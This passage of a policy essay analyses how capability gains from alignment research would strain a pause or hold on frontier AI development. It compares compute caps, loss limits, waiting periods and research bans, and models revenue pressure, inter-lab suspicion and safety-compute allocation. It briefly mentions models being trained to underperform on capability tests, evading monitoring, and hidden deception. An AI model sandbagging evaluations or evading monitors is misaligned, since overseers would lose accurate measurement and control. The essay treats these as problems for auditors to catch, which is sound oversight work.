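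The third drawback is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. During a capability hold, a lab's alignment and capability teams would both be trying to improve the same environments and the models that score them, and a loss limit would constrain neither team.

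Pachocki acknowledged that his proposal missed progress outside pretraining. He also noted that losses are hard to compare between labs and only weakly connected to tests of particular dangers, and that it is uncertain how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues take the omission of post-training seriously because they think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That AI could then probably help build even smarter ones despite the limit. They still think a loss limit would do some good if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow progress and set a standard that labs could tighten later.

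Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Overall capability would pick up spillover from alignment work most directly. If better feedback raised the finished model's score from 137 to 149, an auditor could record the gain without having to decide whether the project was really alignment research.

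A loss limit has one advantage for alignment over a ban on frontier pretraining runs. Under a simple loss limit, a lab could train a new base model on documents about well-behaved AI, as Tice and colleagues did, as long as the model's loss stayed above the limit. A ban would stop that experiment even if the new model was no more capable than the old one.

Any limit of this kind would have to cover unreleased models, because otherwise a lab could keep using better models for its own research. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, and that the one from November has a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model.

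### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which AI models may help with research. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes that a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after it is ready. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei's reason, as quoted by Lifland, is that AI already does a great deal of harmless routine work in building AI, but might soon be able to build its own successor without humans understanding it. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between the two.

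In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (LessWrong, 2026) distinguish this kind of "lag" from a "freeze". Under a lag, a lab may use only models above a certain age for AI research, so the permitted models keep improving. Under a freeze, it may never use models above a fixed level of capability. They consider compute caps about as good as either or slightly better. They would prefer to combine a cap, which slows progress immediately, with a lag or freeze, whose benefits build up over time.

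Amodei's rule depends on what the lab uses the new model for. Researchers could, from the model's first day, have it look for deception in other models or write software for an interpretability study. Having it score answers for training its successor would probably break the rule. The rule would still allow people to build a better reward model with older AI. Some spillover would therefore continue, but the rule would keep the strongest agents from adding to it. That matters most if, as in some of the earlier calculations, AI agents could multiply the amount of alignment research many times.

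Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from their suggested nine-month lag, but would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without them, alignment researchers would have to work with assistants that were nine months out of date, which would slow their research along with everyone else's. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing safety research with newer models only within the share of compute whose results must be public. Because a rule on a lab's own use doesn't cover its customers, auditors would also have to check that the lab wasn't getting an outside company to do the research with the new model.

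Anthropic is trying a shorter version. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Separately, it has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. Lifland reports how much time the AI Futures Project's model suggests each measure would buy, along with the longer waiting period Amodei proposed:

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
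|---|---|
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

For the longer waiting period, the project generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. The medians come from very wide ranges of possible outcomes, so comparing the measures is more informative than looking at any single figure.

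The six-week delay gains two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The gain is small because the delay happens only once, while the waiting periods apply to each new model, and because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. If new methods double the effectiveness of compute every six months, the same chips will be about 17 percent more effective when training begins six weeks late, and the resulting model will be better than the one the lab would have trained on time.

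Lifland calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang", and a loss limit has the same problem. Labs could keep discovering better ways to pretrain, and use them all at once when the limit rose. Competitors could steal the methods in the meantime. Improvements in feedback would build up too, but a lab could apply them to its existing base model at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to restrict progress in pretraining methods as well as the training runs. They admit that nearly every rule leaves labs with some way to raise capability quickly once it is lifted. Under a compute cap, for example, labs would have a stock of chips that they could quickly switch back to capability research.

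### Research bans

The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, goes further than any of these rules. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and post-training runs of more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

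These training limits are far below current practice. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with far fewer. Even a run of 10²⁵ operations would be ten times the draft's limit.

The draft's compute limits alone would not have prevented InstructGPT, because its reinforcement learning took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a twentieth of what the draft would allow for post-training. Post-training is much larger now, but a small run with a better reward model can still raise capability a lot. To stop this kind of gain, a government would have to rely on the ban on research.

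The draft's governing body could approve exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Interpretability and theory would also be fairly easy to defend as long as they didn't lead to better training methods. Scalable oversight would be much harder to classify, because the same verifier can be used for both safety and capability work.

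A ban of this kind requires officials to predict what a project will lead to before anyone has done it. They could do this quite well for a reward model that a lab plans to use in post-training, but they would have had little chance of predicting that work on induction heads would later influence H3 and Hyena. If officials err on the side of caution, as Westover and Sheffield recommend for compute, a ban stops the project entirely, whereas a compute cap would only make it compete for a limited share of chips.

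### Four projects under each rule

Suppose a lab proposes four projects during a hold. The first trains a reward model that no longer overrates long answers, and uses it to retrain the lab's main assistant. The second has two existing models debate in front of human judges, but doesn't use their verdicts for training. The third studies the internal activity of an existing model for signs of deception. The fourth tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, using light retraining to reveal latent ability. The table gives the most likely treatment of each project. Some entries, especially for the draft agreement, would depend on how officials interpreted the text.

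| Rule | Better reward model | Debate protocol | Interpretability study | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Counts towards the cap | Probably exempt | Usually exempt | Usually exempt |
| Compulsory publication | Allowed if published | Allowed if published | Allowed if published | Allowed, but details may need to stay private |
| Loss limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
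| Limit on tested capability | Allowed until the assistant reaches the limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, and needed to enforce the limit |
| Waiting period | Allowed without the newest model's help | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, even on the newest model |
| Delay of one pretraining run | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft international agreement | Probably forbidden | Uncertain | Probably allowed | Allowed with approval |

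The debate project would change category if the lab began to train a model on the judges' verdicts, even if the protocol stayed the same. Dean and Larsen's logs would record whether a model's output feeds into training and what research jobs it starts, so an auditor could trace the verdicts into a training run without guessing why the team collected them. The same check would distinguish interpretability studies that use their detectors as a reward, as Goodfire did, from those that don't.

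Compulsory publication is a poor fit for the evaluation because a full account of how researchers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone make one. Lifland and colleagues would let researchers request redactions case by case, which should be enough if the auditors are quick and understand the subject. The retrained copy of the model is also dangerous, but the lab could delete it after the test.

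The rules differ most clearly in how they treat the reward model. A loss limit or a delayed pretraining run would not restrict it, however useful it made the assistant. A compute cap would count its compute but might still allow it because it uses so little. A limit on the assistant's tested capability would let the lab improve its feedback freely until the assistant reached that limit, which is much closer to what most supporters of a hold want.

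That limit would need good tests. A lab could train its models to do badly on them, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by retraining the models on the tested skills and using AI to search the lab's research for signs of it. The tests would also miss any know-how the lab saved for its next base model, so auditors would need the compute records too.

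## How capability gains from alignment work would press on a hold

Even strict rules would let some capability gains through, and each gain would change the incentives of the lab that made it and of its rivals. No frontier lab has yet been through a long hold, so the evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory, company accounts and outside reviews of current models.

### Revenue

A lab still has to pay for compute during a hold. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Gan takes these figures from Anthropic's registration statement, a document that companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic also reports there that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the chips. A hold would not cancel those commitments, so the lab would need to earn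 money from chips it had meant for training.

At first Anthropic could sell more of its existing model, since it states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. But in a joint hold every lab would do the same, and prices would fall. Gan cites an estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one, so a 10 percent price cut raises sales by a little more than 10 percent and leaves revenue nearly unchanged. If that estimate is right, labs together could not earn much more by selling more of the same product. A better product might bring in new spending, and research on feedback would be one of the few permitted ways to make one. Over a longer period, though, customers may find many new uses for cheap AI.

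A lab earns nothing from an improved research copy until the copy is released, so the need for revenue also gives the lab a reason to release quickly. The pressure could grow later in the hold, as improvements to the same base model run out. A lab whose customers had come to expect a better version every few months would then have a strong reason to train a new base model. Whether it would do so probably depends on the penalty for breaking the hold.

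### Suspicion and copying

Labs in a joint hold would watch each other's models for signs of cheating. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is secretly training a larger model, and then the rival's model improves noticeably. If 90 percent of cheating labs would show such a gain but only 5 percent of honest labs would, the chance that the rival is cheating rises to 67 percent, and the lab has good reason to demand an inspection. But if alignment research gives half of honest labs the same gain, the chance rises only to 17 percent. A nervous lab may then accuse honest rivals, and a cheating lab can credit its gains to alignment research.

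An honest lab may also find it hard to prove that it kept to the hold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, had unusually good access to Anthropic's private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Likewise, the best proof that a gain came from better feedback may be the feedback method, which the lab won't want to show to a competitor. An auditor could examine the method in private, but the competitor would then have to trust the auditor.

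This is even harder between countries. Carlsmith thinks an international body would struggle to approve further AI development unless the participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets, and he expects it would be hard to persuade them to do that.

Rivals can also copy a capability gain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead over China "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying research secrets. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so rivals could learn from an improved assistant once a lab released it, even if the lab kept the training method secret.

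Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also believes that much Chinese progress follows from American progress, but draws the more hopeful conclusion that if American labs slow down, the labs that copy them will too. That is plausible as long as the American labs do slow down, but every capability gain from alignment research that becomes public weakens the effect.

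### Outgrowing a safety assessment

A hold usually starts from a judgement that existing models are safe enough to keep running. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

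If a model is safe mainly because it is too weak to do much harm, making it more capable reduces the safety margin, though better alignment may increase it at the same time. The risk is roughly the chance that the model attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a year of work on feedback halves the chance of an attempt but triples the chance of success, the risk rises by 50 percent even though the model is better aligned.

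Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) also depends on what its models can do. It starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. A ban on larger models would reduce that danger but do nothing about changes from further post-training, which labs already treat as a risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after recent incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

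The margin may already be thin for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper bound on the risk even for the next few months.

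According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models only within a specified scope. A lab in a hold could limit its conclusions in the same way and repeat the assessment whenever retraining took its model outside that scope. If the lab never retrained the model, the original assessment would remain applicable for much longer.

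### Catching up after the hold

Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a lab's stock of chips keeps growing whatever the lab does, so a lab that pauses has more compute at each later level of capability. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, four times as much compute doubles the speed of research, and a lab at full speed reaches its final model in 18 months. If the lab stops all capability research for the first year, it restarts with four times the compute and, by Gan's equations, needs only about 11 more months to reach the final model. The pause therefore delays that model by about five months.

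Methods accumulated through alignment research would shorten the delay further. If they made capability research 50 percent faster, the lab would need about eight months after the restart, and the delay would fall to about two months. Such a speedup is easier to imagine now that AI does much of the research. Christiano (2026) explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that once AI research is fully automated, better training and algorithms directly improve the automated researchers and increase their number. For example, a grader that taught agents to run experiments properly would help alignment research during the hold and capability research once the hold ended.

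In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause reduces the part of the danger that builds up with every month a lab spends at a risky level of capability. An early pause can therefore lower the total danger even if researchers learn nothing from it. But the model leaves out the time people need to adjust. Carlsmith worries that a release of built-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it.

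### How gains could ease the pressure

Improvements to an existing model could also make a hold easier to keep. A lab that can still find cheap gains like InstructGPT's has less need for a larger model. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or no time.

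Capability gains from alignment work do less to ease the pressure on a hold if that pressure comes from competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If every lab's assistant improves equally, none gains customers from the others, and the first lab to train a larger model still gets ahead.

Capability gains are more useful to labs on hold when their rivals keep racing than when everyone stops. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a plan in which the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. If that lead is six months and the paused labs make no progress, the rival catches up in six months. If alignment research keeps them moving at 16 percent of normal speed, the rival needs about seven. The extra month disappears if the rival copies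 the methods and speeds up by the same amount. The gains also bring the paused labs closer to dangerous capability.

Another advantage of a method that improves both safety and performance is that labs will adopt it without a legal requirement, as they did with RLHF. If refusal training badly damaged a model's reasoning, only an unusually conscientious lab would use it unless a regulator required it. Voluntary adoption matters most for labs outside a hold, because nobody can order them to use a method. But a lab that adopts a method to improve performance may keep only the part that helps performance.

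### Christiano's argument about abrupt change

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano argued that holding back useful alignment work would slow AI at first but make later change more abrupt. People would go on underestimating AI until they discovered their mistake, and then money and talent would rush in. For a similar reason, he would much rather the training run that produces a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, if that run is going to happen anyway, because a field that still spends little can scale up very fast. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay, especially since he thought most effective safety work would happen with models close to being dangerous.

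He compared the alternative to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and voters would oppose new ones. Someone who only wants lower taxes might try this, but it makes existing taxes worse for everyone.

The public's surprise at ChatGPT supports the first part of his argument. How well the argument applies to a hold depends on the kind of gain. If a model's weights already contain an ability, leaving it hidden risks a later surprise, perhaps when someone who has stolen the weights draws it out. But if the ability would come only from new alignment research, holding it back leaves no hidden ability for people to underestimate, at least until the know-how accumulates. A law that lifted the hold gradually could also limit the rush of spending.

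A lab could correct people's impressions by publishing test results instead of releasing a better product. This is a reasonable but weaker substitute, because few people read evaluations and the tests are becoming less informative. Westover, on the opposite side of the debate, raises the same concern. He wants much stronger limits on AI companies, but worries that a system that only blocks dangerous releases would discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, giving the public a false sense of security.

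Christiano has since become much more worried about speed. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Without a slowdown, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is compatible with his earlier position. He said he was not worried about a slightly earlier ChatGPT partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018. Much more is happening now, so by his reasoning a week of delay is worth more.

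### Gan's model of who pays for safety

More safety research during a hold or a slowdown takes chips from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research. The lab's starting split (50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research, 45 percent customers) and the equation for capability are the same as before. Safety research builds up knowledge S, and the danger per month is

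λ = (h + k · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

where h is the danger of spending a month at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each step to a higher one, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. Knowledge reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion. At the starting safety share, it takes about eight months to halve them. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative danger H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

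A regulator then tries to minimize that probability. Over the 18 months, it may deprive customers of no more than about two months of normal service, and it may not delay any level of capability by more than a year.

Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately but does not delay the final model. Each chip taken from capability research instead reduces the danger by about 25 percent more, because the delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up. The delay also makes customers wait longer for a better model and for more chips, since the lab will no longer need its capability research compute once that model is finished and can give it to them.

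Gan's main result is that the choice depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use once the final model was finished. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, delay is a large loss, and the compute for extra safety research should come from the customers' share. If they could use less, some of it should come from capability research.

| Allocation | If full speed gives a 75% chance of catastrophe | If full speed gives 25% |
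|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Safety share of 14.8% throughout, paid for by customers | 58% | 16% |
| Same cost to customers, with most safety research early | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose the same amount in the last two rows, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from timing. The best plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less when chips are diverted early because there are fewer chips and the model they run is weaker. In both columns this plan cuts the cumulative danger by almost half.

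The AI Futures Project set both the starting figure of 75 percent and the productivity of safety research by judgement, so these results are not forecasts.

Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In Gan's scenario, capability research is the cheaper source whenever it takes more than about 64 percent of compute, though some of the 73 percent pays for other things. This modestly supports the kind of reallocation a hold would bring, because it would affect customers less than people might expect.

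### When safety research also raises capability

Gan then assumes that a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, as Lifland and colleagues do. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, capability research runs only about 2 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

Surprisingly, a regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could reach about 53 percent, which is lower than the best constant plan could reach without spillover. Customers would get better models sooner, which would make up for some of the service they had lost, and the regulator could use the difference for more safety research. This depends on counting earlier capability as a benefit to customers. Supporters of a hold want it because they think earlier capability is dangerous, so they may not accept the trade.

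The same assumption has a much larger effect in a full hold. Take Gan's "pause with safety", in which capability research gets nothing and safety research gets 55 percent of compute. The speed of capability progress, compared with full speed, is

√( 0.2 × 0.55 / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05) ) ≈ 46 percent

Gan does not run this case, and it probably overstates the effect of spillover. Under a square-root law, the first units of compute are by far the most productive, which may not be true of research not aimed at capability. The ratio of one fifth is also a guess. But the calculation shows that spillover too small to matter in a slowdown could undo much of a pause.

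### Ways to limit the pressure

Labs could test new methods only on weaker models, which are enough for most published safety research. This would keep their best models unchanged, but some results won't carry over to stronger models, as Anthropic found with its agents' weak-to-strong method. Alexander's plan is nearly the opposite, because labs would delay their pause until the last moment so that they could do alignment research on very advanced AI. As a compromise, labs could develop methods on weak models, run a single final test on a copy of the strongest one, and then delete the copy.

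A lab could also keep its methods secret. Suppose five labs each face a 4 percent chance of a serious accident, and one of them finds a method that halves it. If that lab publishes the method and everyone adopts it, the chance of at least one accident falls from 18.5 to 9.6 percent. It falls only to 16.8 percent if the lab keeps the method to itself. Publishing would be worse only if the method's capability gain more than doubled the danger at the other labs. That could happen with a method for training agents, but it seems unlikely for most alignment research, because few ideas of any kind raise capability much.

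Blanket secrecy would therefore do more harm than good, and a lab would do better to review its results and withhold only the few that look most useful for capability. Conjecture, an alignment company, has published its internal policy for handling ideas that could accelerate AGI. The policy's reviewers disagreed about parts of it, and Conjecture presented it as a starting point for better policies. Secrecy also requires good security, because an unpublished method can still be stolen. Labs in the same hold could share methods privately, which would recover some of the lost safety benefit but give more people access to the methods.

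Keeping a method out of deployed models is a milder version of the same choice. Other labs can still read about it, but customers are left with the known faults, and the lab learns less. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning, such as what a lab discovers by studying the models its customers use, needs no dedicated compute. If the deployed model never changes, the lab finds out little about how its new methods behave in real work.

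Westover recommends choosing alignment projects that don't improve capabilities too much. By the square-root law above, work with a quarter of the usual spillover would only halve progress during the pause, from 46 to 23 percent of full speed. It would also mean less work on scalable oversight. Labs would have to know which projects have low spillover, and Gan's model suggests that finding out is very valuable. A regulator who doesn't know which of the model's 13 versions of safety research applies may choose a plan with a risk 5.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable. Learning whether spillover exists removes that excess risk entirely, while learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

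A hold could also allow a fixed budget of capability gains. Suppose a model were allowed to gain five points on an index like Anthropic's, about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. A lab would then have a reason to choose the projects that improved safety most per point, and could use scalable oversight where it mattered. Rivals would expect small improvements and have less cause for suspicion. The budget should depend on how much stronger the model could get before it was capable enough to be dangerous, but METR's reviews suggest that this margin is small and hard to measure. If the tests were off by two points, a lab could gain seven, and a single index might miss a large jump in one dangerous skill.

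Labs would probably use the whole budget, with product teams competing against safety teams for points. A lab might then find a fix for some kind of model deception in the tenth month and have no points left for it. The rules could reserve some points for urgent fixes, though labs would be tempted to describe product improvements as urgent too.
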